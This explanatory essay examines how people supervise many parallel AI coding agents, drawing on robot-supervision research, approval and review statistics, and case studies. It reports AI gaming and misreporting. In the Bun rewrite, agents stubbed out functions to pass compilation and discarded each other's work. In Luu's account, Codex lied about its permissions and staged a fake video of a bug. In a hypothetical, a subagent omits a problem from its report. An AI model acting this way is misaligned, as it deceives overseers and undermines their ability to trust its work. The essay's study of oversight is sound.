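AI companies measure usage in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes. Tokenmaxxing means using as many as possible, often because an employer or colleagues treat a high total as a sign of productivity. In WBUR's radio discussion *Why the tech world is 'tokenmaxxing'*, the TechCrunch reporter Tim Fernholz described companies with live leaderboards that rank engineers or teams by tokens or pull requests. Brian Elliott, who advises companies on organising work, said that a growing number of companies counted AI use in performance ratings and that some wouldn't promote people who didn't use it extensively. An engineer at a large technology company, identified only as A, said her employer tracked what percentage of its finished code AI had written, "and the higher that percentage, the better".

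Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, has said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Fernholz compared the idea to judging a bus driver by how much petrol the bus burns, and noted that Nvidia makes money whenever anyone uses a token.

These accounts are decent evidence that some employers reward AI use. It is less clear whether the rewards make people open more sessions. Opening more sessions would be an easy way to climb a leaderboard, and a ranking by pull requests would encourage it as much as a ranking by tokens. But if employer pressure were a main cause of parallel work, people with organisational accounts should run more sessions at once than people who pay for themselves, and in the Codex data they run slightly fewer. Many of those organisations may have no leaderboard, though, and the effect could be strong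 in the ones that do.

Tokens are a poor measure of output. *Jellyfish AI Coding Productivity Study 2026* (2026), a summary of data on 7,548 engineers, reports that the heaviest users produced twice as many pull requests with ten times as many tokens, or five times as many tokens per pull request. Fernholz said Uber's technology chief reported that the company had spent its annual budget for AI coding tools in a few months.

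### The case for one session

Some work has to happen in order. The woman with the recipe site wants the ingredient list to ignore accents the same way the main search does, so one agent has to find a method that works for the search before another can copy it. If she starts both at once, she may get two different methods and have to choose between them. One member of the Microsoft group found that running overlapping jobs on the same code in parallel meant spending "more time later reconciling all of the differences" than doing them one after another.

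Agents can also do the same job twice. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dipankar Sarkar ran 32 agents at once. Without any coordination, 78% of their work was duplicated. Locks, which mark a task as taken, reduced this only to 64%. When the agents also had a shared record of which tasks were complete, duplication fell to zero and they finished 8 tasks per round instead of 2.33. Few people run 32 agents on one pool of tasks, and someone with three sessions can remember which tasks are done, so the experiment is more relevant to people who let agents divide up the work themselves.

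*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the code behind eleven harnesses, advises harness makers to stay with a single agent unless a job has a broad exploratory phase that clearly benefits from several. It cites a warning that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and that coding has fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does. A chat is a low baseline, since even one coding agent uses more tokens than that. The warning also concerns agents that share one job. Two unrelated jobs should use about as many tokens in parallel as one after the other, apart from any used to merge the work.

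Dividing a job among subagents may not make the work parallel. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) examined 354 runs of each of three harnesses. In 24.3% of the Codex runs, the main agent started subagents but no two of them worked at the same time.

People working with several copies of a project also lose track of their work. In February, Willison (2026) wrote that he had reached "parallel agent psychosis". He knew he had built a feature the day before but couldn't find the branch, worktree or cloud machine that held it. The feature had been in a temporary folder that vanished when his computer crashed, and Claude Code recovered it from the session's history. Other people don't enjoy the work. A, the engineer on the radio programme, had liked solving problems and now felt she was "babysitting AI".

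The best evidence that parallel sessions help is modest and comes from METR. Its staff saved more time per task on days when they had more agents working. The heaviest user finished his Claude Code tasks about twelve times as fast as a model estimated he would have without AI, and the other six finished theirs two to six times as fast. METR doesn't claim that the extra agents caused the savings, and it thinks the figures overstate the real gain. People give spare agents jobs they would otherwise have skipped. One employee looked back over eight pull requests and found that the equivalent of three and a half would not have been done without AI.

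## How many agents can one person supervise?

The number of agents one person can keep busy depends on how long each works alone and how much attention it needs when it stops. Robotics researchers turned this into a formula in the early 2000s because they wanted one operator to direct several robots. The formula also gives a useful first estimate for coding agents.

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagined a simple robot crossing ground full of rocks and trees. The operator gives it a direction and a distance, and can then do something else until the robot has travelled that far or meets an obstacle. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot, or a coding agent, works usefully before it needs a person. It ends when effectiveness drops below an acceptable minimum, even if the robot is still moving. Olsen and Goodrich warned that effectiveness is easy to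 misjudge, because a robot heading quickly into a dead end looks effective.

Interaction time (IT) is how long the person takes to understand the agent's state and give it what it needs. IT is hard to measure because most of this happens in the person's head.

Each agent goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT and takes up IT of the person's time. It therefore needs a share of IT/(NT + IT) of that person's attention. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep busy at once, is the number of such shares that fit into all of the person's time:

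fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

While the person deals with one agent, NT/IT others can be working. The agent the person is dealing with accounts for the "+ 1".

### Twelve agents

Suppose the woman with the recipe site has agents that each work for 20 minutes and then need three minutes of her time. Her fan-out is 20/3 + 1, or about 7.7. She can supervise seven agents with a little time to spare, but an eighth will sometimes have to wait.

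If she opens twelve agents, she needs 12 × 3 = 36 minutes to attend to each once. In those 36 minutes, each agent works for 20, waits for 13 and has her attention for 3. The table shows what happens with other numbers.

| Agents | Each works alone for | Each waits for her | Working at once, on average | Share of her time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 minutes | 0 minutes | 4.3 | 65% |
| 7 | 20 minutes | 0 minutes | 6.1 | 91% |
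| 8 | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 6.7 | 100% |
| 12 | 20 minutes | 13 minutes | 6.7 | 100% |
| 12 | 60 minutes | 0 minutes | 11.4 | 57% |

She can answer 20 agents an hour at three minutes each, whether she has eight open or twelve. Each answer gives an agent another 20 minutes of work, so eight agents already fill her time, and the other four lengthen the queue without increasing output. If the agents could work for an hour at a time, her fan-out would be 21, and twelve of them would take up 57% of her time.

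Planning to use all of it would be unwise. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, she should run five of the 20-minute agents rather than seven. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators sharing a group of robots and also found signs that people may do better below full capacity.

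The table is also optimistic because it spaces the agents' questions evenly. If she starts seven similar jobs together, they will probably all stop at about the same time. Questions also bunch together by chance. If the working and answering times vary randomly around the same averages (with an exponential distribution), a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 4.2 minutes per question with seven agents. On average, only 5.1 of them are working, although she has nothing to do 23% of the time.

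### Experiments with robots and drones

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea by holding races. Eight people at a time searched a simulated maze for ten targets, and each had 18 robots, more than anyone could use. Olsen and Wood offered cash prizes because some earlier volunteers had taken their payment without really trying.

The number of robots people kept moving at once depended heavily on how well the robots could navigate on their own. The average was 1.46 when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 when they could bounce off obstacles, and 5.11 when they planned a path around them. In a maze with fewer obstacles, people kept 9.09 of the planning robots moving. In the original maze, a smaller display that forced people to scroll reduced the average from 5.11 to 3.97, so people may also be able to supervise fewer coding agents from a phone.

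Extra robots were also useless when there was no room for them. In early trials, all the robots started in one corner, and only a few could work at the edge of the explored area. A coding project with three independent jobs has a similar limit, even if its owner could supervise more agents.

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) measured what people achieved with different numbers of robots. Twelve people each completed six eight-minute sessions with two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which had to fetch objects from a maze. Before a robot could pick up an object it had reached, the operator had to find a particular city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for work such as interpreting a camera image. The score was the number of objects brought out minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out.

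Results improved as teams grew to six robots, then levelled off. With six or eight robots, operators brought out only about three more objects than with two, although they reached objects deeper in the maze. They also left more robots behind than with two or four. The best team size was between four and six. As teams grew, operators were less likely to attend to the robot that most needed them.

The formula didn't reliably predict this result. When Crandall and Cummings measured neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT) with two robots, NT/IT + 1 gave too low a fan-out, and the estimate rose almost in step with the number of robots in the session. This happened because operators with only two robots kept changing the robots' routes, which cut neglect time short, while operators with eight left them alone. A developer who times her agents while running only two could likewise underestimate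 how many she can supervise, since she has plenty of time to interrupt them.

### Agents that wait unnoticed

An agent can wait because its supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of delay. Twelve people, most with some flying experience, each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, but operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened.

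Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue while the operator finished with another drone. Delays in which the operator hadn't realised that a drone needed help averaged 264 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell added these waiting times (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the harder sessions, this reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The reduction was smallest with software that armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. But unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in both the easier and harder sessions.

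If the woman takes four minutes to notice each question, the revised formula cuts her fan-out from 7.7 to 3.9. That is probably too low, because the formula counts the four minutes as time spent on that agent, when she may have been answering another. The revised formula also gave estimates that were too low, though fairly consistent, in Crandall and Cummings's maze.

Developers miss their agents' questions. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 Microsoft developers, who watched for a spinning symbol to stop or clicked through their windows to see which agent had finished. Errors and requests for clarification needed the quickest response, but the developers missed these most often. "When I come across [an]other session it's stuck there," one said. Ten of the 14 arranged their screens to see every session at a glance, but they still missed changes when absorbed in one of them.

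Long and colleagues then tested whether software could help. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to parallel sessions, had 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs. They did this once with GitHub's Copilot alone and once with ParallelPilot, a tool that suggests how to divide the jobs, keeps a record of each session and highlights any agent that needs an answer. With Copilot alone, they ran an average of 2.31 agents at their busiest moment and finished 4.19 jobs. With ParallelPilot, they ran 3.25 and finished 5.69. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how well they noticed agents that had finished or needed input rose from 3.63 to 6.19.

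The experiment can't show how many agents a person could manage with such a tool. Two of the jobs changed the same file, and a third depended on the result of a fourth, so only four could run at once without overlapping. The developers also didn't have to review or merge any code, which would take some of their time in ordinary work.

### Remembering the task and reading the result

Interaction time includes more than typing an answer. Olsen and Wood divided it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling its situation, deciding what it should do and giving the command. Choosing and recalling should both take longer with more robots.

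The evidence from robots is mixed on whether each interaction takes more effort when one person supervises more of them. When Olsen and Wood slowed down the robots that bounced off obstacles, people kept 4.44 of them moving instead of 1.62, and the estimated effort for each interaction was 39% higher. But Crandall and Cummings found that interactions were about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. In both experiments the operator could see on a map where a robot was and where it was going, and so had little to remember.

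The state of a coding session is harder to see, because much of it is in a long conversation. One of the Microsoft developers concentrated on one window and then "couldn't remember or even find" what they had told Copilot to do in another. Of the 16 developers in the later experiment, 15 had previously struggled to work out why their agents had made particular decisions. If remembering the task adds two minutes to each of the woman's three-minute answers, her fan-out falls from 7.7 to 5. Seven of the 14 developers in the interviews kept notes of decisions and results, partly so they could resume a session faster.

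Agents also do worse when they switch between tasks. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coding agents that had to return to a task after working on other unfinished tasks in the same project. The interruptions lowered the share of tasks they solved by an average of 11.5 percentage points. In one harness, OpenCode, adding a program that picked out the relevant history and kept short summaries of each task raised completion by 5.5 to 15.5 points. The loss from switching is a reason to give each task its own session, although the person then has more sessions to track.

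Reading finished work usually takes longer than answering a question. Suppose each of the woman's jobs involves an hour of agent work, two questions that take her three minutes each, and 15 minutes to read the result and set the next job. She spends 21 minutes for each hour of agent work, so her fan-out is 60/21 + 1, or about 3.9. These numbers are invented, but they show how three sessions, the number most of the Microsoft developers ran, could fully occupy someone. For a person who answers questions and reads the results, three to five agents is a more realistic limit than twelve.

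### What longer runs change

If the woman's agents stopped asking questions, she would spend 15 minutes on each hour of agent work, and her fan-out would rise from 3.9 to 5. If they then took on three-hour jobs that she could still check in 15 minutes, her fan-out would be 13. But a three-hour job may produce three times as much to read, and with 45 minutes of reading, her fan-out would be 5 again. Longer runs let her supervise many more agents only if checking the results doesn't take proportionally longer.

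The sharp rise in very large Codex requests in early 2026 shows that people were giving agents bigger jobs, but it doesn't show how long the agents could work without help.

Preparing an agent for a long run also takes time. The METR employee whose agents ran for hours wrote detailed plans first. If a plan takes half an hour to write and keeps an agent working for two hours, fan-out is at most 5, and time spent reading the result lowers it further. Olsen and Goodrich had described the same problem with a robot that could act alone for a long time but needed its orders in formal logic. Writing the orders could take more time than the robot's independence saved.

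They also pointed out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. An agent that takes an hour to do a 20-minute job can be left alone for longer, so one person can run more such agents, but each gets less done.

### One engineer and 64 agents

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner supervised far more agents than any of these estimates would suggest. He created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, including Claude Code. Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused leaks and crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used agents to translate Bun into Rust in 11 days. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes.

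Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model, so he had an interest in presenting the project as a success. But his account includes false starts and faults, and Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then tried the procedure on three files before using it on all 1,448. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.

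Sumner used about 50 of what Claude Code calls dynamic workflows. Each was a loop that took the next item from a list and gave it to agents to work on and review. At the busiest times, four loops ran at once in separate worktrees, with 16 agents in each. They ran on a rented server, so he didn't have to keep a laptop open.

Software checked most of the work. After the agents translated the files, the Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which became a list of jobs for them. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, which worked on both the old and new versions because they were written in TypeScript. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

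The problems that reached him were mostly faults in the procedure. About two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing a folder began running git commands that set aside or discarded one another's work. He had Claude change the workflow's instructions to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, agents replaced some difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours. In both cases he corrected all the agents at once by changing their instructions.

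He also read a lot of the code, comparing the two versions side by side, and made sure that the tests were running and not being skipped. But he could not have read all 1,009,272 lines that the change added. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute. Even at 40, reading every line would have taken 420 hours, more than the 264 hours in 11 days. The reviewing agents and the tests missed at least 19 faults, which Bun's programmers have since fixed.

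Sumner's case conflicts less with the robot experiments than it seems to from the number 64. At the busiest times he watched four loops, all doing similar work, and monitoring them took up most of the 11 days. The job also suited this method unusually well because the old program showed what each piece of new code should do, over a million automatic checks already existed, and agents could translate most files separately. The woman would have none of these advantages if she asked agents to redesign her recipe site, because no test can measure whether she will like the result.

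The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to do it by hand. Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". That seems fair, and is a reason not to expect the same result from someone opening 64 sessions for the first time.

### Supervising through a coordinating agent

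Sumner decided how to divide the work and had Claude write the loops. A developer can also let a coordinating agent divide a job among subagents and report the results together. The coordinating agent can answer many of the subagents' questions itself, so the developer has to step in less often.

The developer then sees less of the work. Suppose the woman asks a coordinating agent to make every search on her site ignore accents. It gives the recipe search to one subagent and the ingredient list to another. The second subagent notices that a search for "pâte", the French word for pastry dough, now also finds recipes for pâté. It decides that this doesn't matter and leaves it out of its report, so the coordinating agent tells the woman that both searches work.

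She may also miss failed attempts and the questions that the coordinating agent answered for her. The harness may keep the subagents' conversations, but reading them would take the time she hoped to save. In the Bun project, the empty functions made compiler errors disappear, so a summary that counted only errors would have shown good progress.

Cummings and Mitchell had already warned that a drone operator in an unfamiliar situation might not understand enough to tell whether the automation was working properly. Software that organises the work can also be distracting. One version of their drone software predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators spent so long trying to improve the schedule that they neglected the drones. In the harder sessions, the drones waited longer in queues than they did with a version that showed the schedule without suggesting changes,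 or with one that fired weapons automatically.

Developers using ParallelPilot still talk to each agent directly rather than through a coordinating agent, but its summaries had a similar limitation. Developers' rating of how clearly they saw overall progress rose from 3.44 to 6.06 out of 7. Their sense of being in control rose only from 3.94 to 4.31, and their rating of how well they could redirect an agent rose only from 3.94 to 4.13. With 16 participants, the last two increases could easily be due to chance. The one participant who preferred working without the tool was "scared of giving up control" and admitted to "not thinking as hard" while using it. Long and colleagues recommend that such tools let developers move quickly from a summary to the code and records behind it.

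## How well do people check the work of many agents?

People approve almost every command their coding agents ask about, and in one experiment, more than a thousand testers approved most of the dangerous ones. People check plans and finished code more carefully, but agents now write code faster than their users can read it.

A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, steer the agent while it works, or review the result. Approval can prevent irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Each approval request may take only seconds to answer, but developers face dozens or hundreds in a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They also see only the command and have to guess what it will do.

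*Shall We Approve?* (2026) shows that the text of a command may not reveal everything it will do. In one test, the user asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a program called `tool`, which also overwrote a source code file. In another, a command for updating a database also deleted three of its tables. Claude Code's automatic check allowed both commands, and a person would have had little reason to refuse them. The paper proposes running each command in an isolated copy first and giving the approver a short report of what changed. In the second test, a report that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes gave enough reason to block the command.

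Steering can catch a misunderstanding early, but only if the user is watching. If the woman with the recipe site sees an agent rewriting her recipe titles when she wanted it to change only the search, she can stop it after two minutes instead of finding out after an hour. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) lists real-time monitoring separately from steering, and monitoring is what a person with six sessions has least time for.

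Review can catch code that runs but solves the wrong problem or misses a case. It comes too late to stop an email the agent has already sent. It also takes the most attention because the reviewer has to understand the whole change, and the time this reading takes is a major limit on how many agents one person can run at once.

### Approving commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These high approval rates don't prove that people are careless, because someone who checks every command carefully will still approve 98% of them if 98% are harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a job, so they don't agree to everything, although a plan gives them more to disagree with.

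Many users have stopped permission requests from appearing. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of those rules covered all Python or Node commands, which can do nearly anything on the computer.

To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, decides whether the agent may go ahead.

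| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is good evidence that repeated approvals wear down attention. The 13.6% figure may be too low for ordinary work, because none of the testers' own files were at risk, and Anthropic published it to justify a change to its product. But developers would have to catch more than six times as many commands as these testers did to match auto mode.

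A system that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones, so the comparison should also include how often harmless commands are blocked. In an earlier test on 10,000 commands from its employees' ordinary work, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team subscriptions. When auto mode's classifier blocks a command, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

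Auto mode makes parallel sessions easier because fewer of them stop to wait for an answer. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer called Kai uses it for all his coding, usually with three or four sessions open, and checks in when he needs to. But when he has Claude review a colleague's pull request, he switches back to interactive mode and checks its output himself.

### Do experienced users stop looking?

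Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions by hand than new users but interrupt Claude more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work Claude does before it next stops. These figures come from records from late 2025 and early 2026 and cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

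Anthropic favors the explanation that automatic approval grows because people learn when to step in, though the growth could also mean that they stop checking the agents' work. New users who approve every action have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

The higher interruption rate supports Anthropic's interpretation only weakly. An agent that doesn't have to wait for approval may do more in each turn, which leaves more to interrupt. If experienced users' turns were twice as long, an interruption rate of 9% per turn would be slightly less than 5% for each half. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more attentive from the start than those who gave up after ten. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

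A better test would give new and experienced users the same agent errors and record how many they caught and how soon. If experienced users approved fewer actions but caught at least as many errors, they would have learned where to look, whereas catching fewer would mean they had stopped looking. Following the same people over several months would also show whether users change with experience or the careless ones leave.

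Some evidence suggests that knowledge helps people steer agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to classify about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. When sessions ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions ended in verified success, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. But the study measured expertise in the task, which someone can have on their first day with Claude Code. Claude also judged expertise and success from the same transcripts, which could exaggerate the link between them.

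Developers make most corrections after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but rejected or corrected its work, or reported a failure, in 45.7%. People who push back this often are still checking the work. They may have moved their attention from individual commands to results, which is sensible when a mistake is easy to reverse.

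### Who reviews the code?

The amount of work agents produce has become a problem in itself. By June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, according to company figures in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study estimated the effect of AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The company nearly doubled its merged pull requests per engineer in the tenth month.

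Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers reviewed more of them than people did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo or fix stayed flat, but with twice as many changes, that means about twice as many faulty ones in total.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) reports worse results. Faros, which sells software for measuring programming teams, used data from 22,000 developers to compare each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use. In the periods of highest use, pull requests spent about five times as long in review, and 31% more of them were merged without any review. Developers completed 34% more tasks, but bugs per developer rose by 54%, which is about 15% more bugs per task. Incidents per pull request more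 than tripled. These figures are weaker evidence than He and colleagues' comparison, because other things also changed between the periods and Faros has an interest in showing companies that they need measurement. But He and colleagues studied only one company, which was unusually well equipped.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those asked how their reviewing had changed, 71% said it had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. In the interviews, some welcomed the shift because AI had already removed the small faults, while others had run out of time for details.

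Developers who used AI to review code found it no easier to keep up with the volume. This may be partly because those with the most to review were most likely to try it. The developers thought it would help more if employers allowed time for review and authors checked their own changes first. But a developer with six agents is the author of all six changes, so checking them first would add to her work.

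### Are reviewers becoming careless?

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs that people relax as they get used to reviewing agents' code. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects between January and July 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of a person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on the code fell from an average of 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

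The paper favours habituation over justified trust as the explanation, arguing that people with good reason to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect as closely as before. That doesn't follow, because someone with good reason to trust a colleague's work may reasonably spend less time checking it, and better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. The study did not measure whether the code improved.

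*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviewers, complicates the case that they became careless. Although they wrote fewer comments over time, their later comments were as long as the early ones, as varied in vocabulary, and as likely to name particular pieces of code or propose a change. To settle whether they became careless, researchers would have to put comparable faults into changes that people review early and late, or trace how many bugs came from the code they approved.

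*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite trend. In its sample of public projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, which is roughly the share for human-written ones. Both findings could be true if people are reviewing more changes but checking each one less thoroughly.

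The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who looked at the code was the developer who had assigned the work, while 21.5% of human-written changes were examined only by their own developer. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if the developer who assigned the work counts as a reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. Someone who works alone with several agents has no other reviewer, and she may miss the same things in the result that she missed in her instructions.

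Reviewers send some of agents' work back. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) summarises another study, in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. Of those merged, 54.9% needed no further changes, so 46% of the total went in as submitted. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), maintainers merge agents' changes less often than people's, and large changes least often. A developer can therefore save reviewers some work by giving her agents smaller jobs.

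### How much of the output lasts?

The number of merged pull requests measures only output. Baumann and colleagues traced individual lines and found that 59.4% of agent-written code reached a commit (a saved version of the project). Agents themselves replaced another 8.1%, and people discarded almost all of the rest.

When agents wrote nearly all of the committed code in a session, the share that survived was higher, at 65%. This could mean that the code was better or that nobody had looked closely. A security scan supports the second explanation. Per committed line, code from these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many possible vulnerabilities as code that people wrote themselves. The sessions may have involved riskier kinds of software, and not all of a scanner's warnings are real flaws, but a gap that large is a reason to read such code more carefully.

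Saved code may also be worth little. In a May survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value.

Parallel work has made even speed difficult to measure. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. That August, it began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The ten developers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough that a slowdown was still possible.

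In February, METR (2026) called the results unreliable, mainly because more developers had refused to take part rather than work without AI. In a survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some also couldn't say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while the agent ran.

The recipe site shows why that is hard. Suppose the woman starts an agent on the search, then spends ten of the next 40 minutes on the search and the rest on the print layout. If she records 40 minutes for the search, she counts half an hour twice. If she records ten, she leaves out the effort of switching between jobs and any harm to the layout from the interruptions. METR has suggested letting developers in future studies work on several tasks at once. Measuring everything they finish in a week would avoid dividing up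 their hours, but someone would still have to judge what the work was worth.

### A video of a bug

Agents can also produce convincing evidence for a wrong answer. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking Codex, around mid-2025, to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. The usual method is to check a version halfway through the project's history for the bug, then keep halving the range. Git can automate this, but not in Luu's case, because the bug affected how the program responded to a user and the code had no tests.

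He gave Codex a range of dates. It immediately named a change made after that range, which was impossible. When he pointed this out, it named one or two others that were obviously wrong. It then named one that looked plausible, and he asked it to prove or disprove the theory. Codex replied that it had written a test and confirmed that this change had broken the program.

Luu then asked for a video of the complete program running in the normal browser test environment. Codex falsely said it lacked the necessary permissions, but offered to record the program before and after the change using Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser. In the video, the feature worked before the change and failed after it.

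The video was convincing, but something about it bothered him, so he ran both versions himself and tried to trigger the bug by hand. The change had not caused the bug. Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure and filmed it there.

Luu had asked for progressively stronger proof, and each piece came from the same agent. Evidence is useful to the extent that it would look different if the claim were false. Suppose he had thought there was a 50% chance that the change caused the problem, and that Codex would produce such a video 90% of the time if it did and 60% of the time if it didn't. Seeing the video should then have raised his confidence to 60%. If a manual test would show the same pattern for 95% of changes that caused the problem and only 2% of those that didn't, seeing that pattern would have raised his confidence from 50% to about 98%.

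A screenshot or a summary has the same weakness as the video, because the agent chooses what to show. Without reading any code, the woman can do a better check by searching for "creme brulee" on the old version of her site and then on the new one. The search should fail on the old version, which confirms that her test can detect the problem. This takes about a minute but covers only one recipe.

### Can software do the checking?

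Some companies think people should stop reading agents' code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." But the security organisation OWASP and the Debian project, which makes a version of Linux, require human review of every change.

Luu is closer to StrongDM: he is comfortable releasing code that nobody has read if the testing is good enough, and he used agents more after the false video. His confidence comes from about a decade at Centaur, which designed processors. Engineers there didn't review one another's code unless someone wanted help with a tricky part, and they wrote almost no tests by hand. About 1,000 machines generated and ran random tests around the clock for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. By his account, the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a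 year, while typical software companies that rely on review ship perhaps a thousand times as many per person.

Programmers call this method fuzzing or property-based testing. For the recipe site, a program could generate thousands of titles, replace each accented letter with a plain one, and check that a search for the plain version finds the recipe. It would soon test a title like "smørrebrød". A common way of removing accents splits é into an e and an accent but leaves ø unchanged, so a search for "smorrebrod" would find nothing. A person reading the code could easily miss this bug.

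Luu writes that everyone he knows who tried a similar method found bugs immediately, including some that agents had missed when simply asked to look for bugs. Two programmers found faults in major browsers and in the HTML specification. These reports come from enthusiasts, but others can easily confirm a newly discovered bug.

The method needs a correct answer to compare with, and that answer should come from somewhere other than the code under test. If the same agent writes both the search and the list of plain letters, it may omit ø from both. Processors suit random testing because designers know in advance what result each instruction should give. The woman's tests would also pass if a search for "pâte" returned recipes for pâté, because they check only that the expected recipes appear. She would have to decide this was wrong before a test could catch it.

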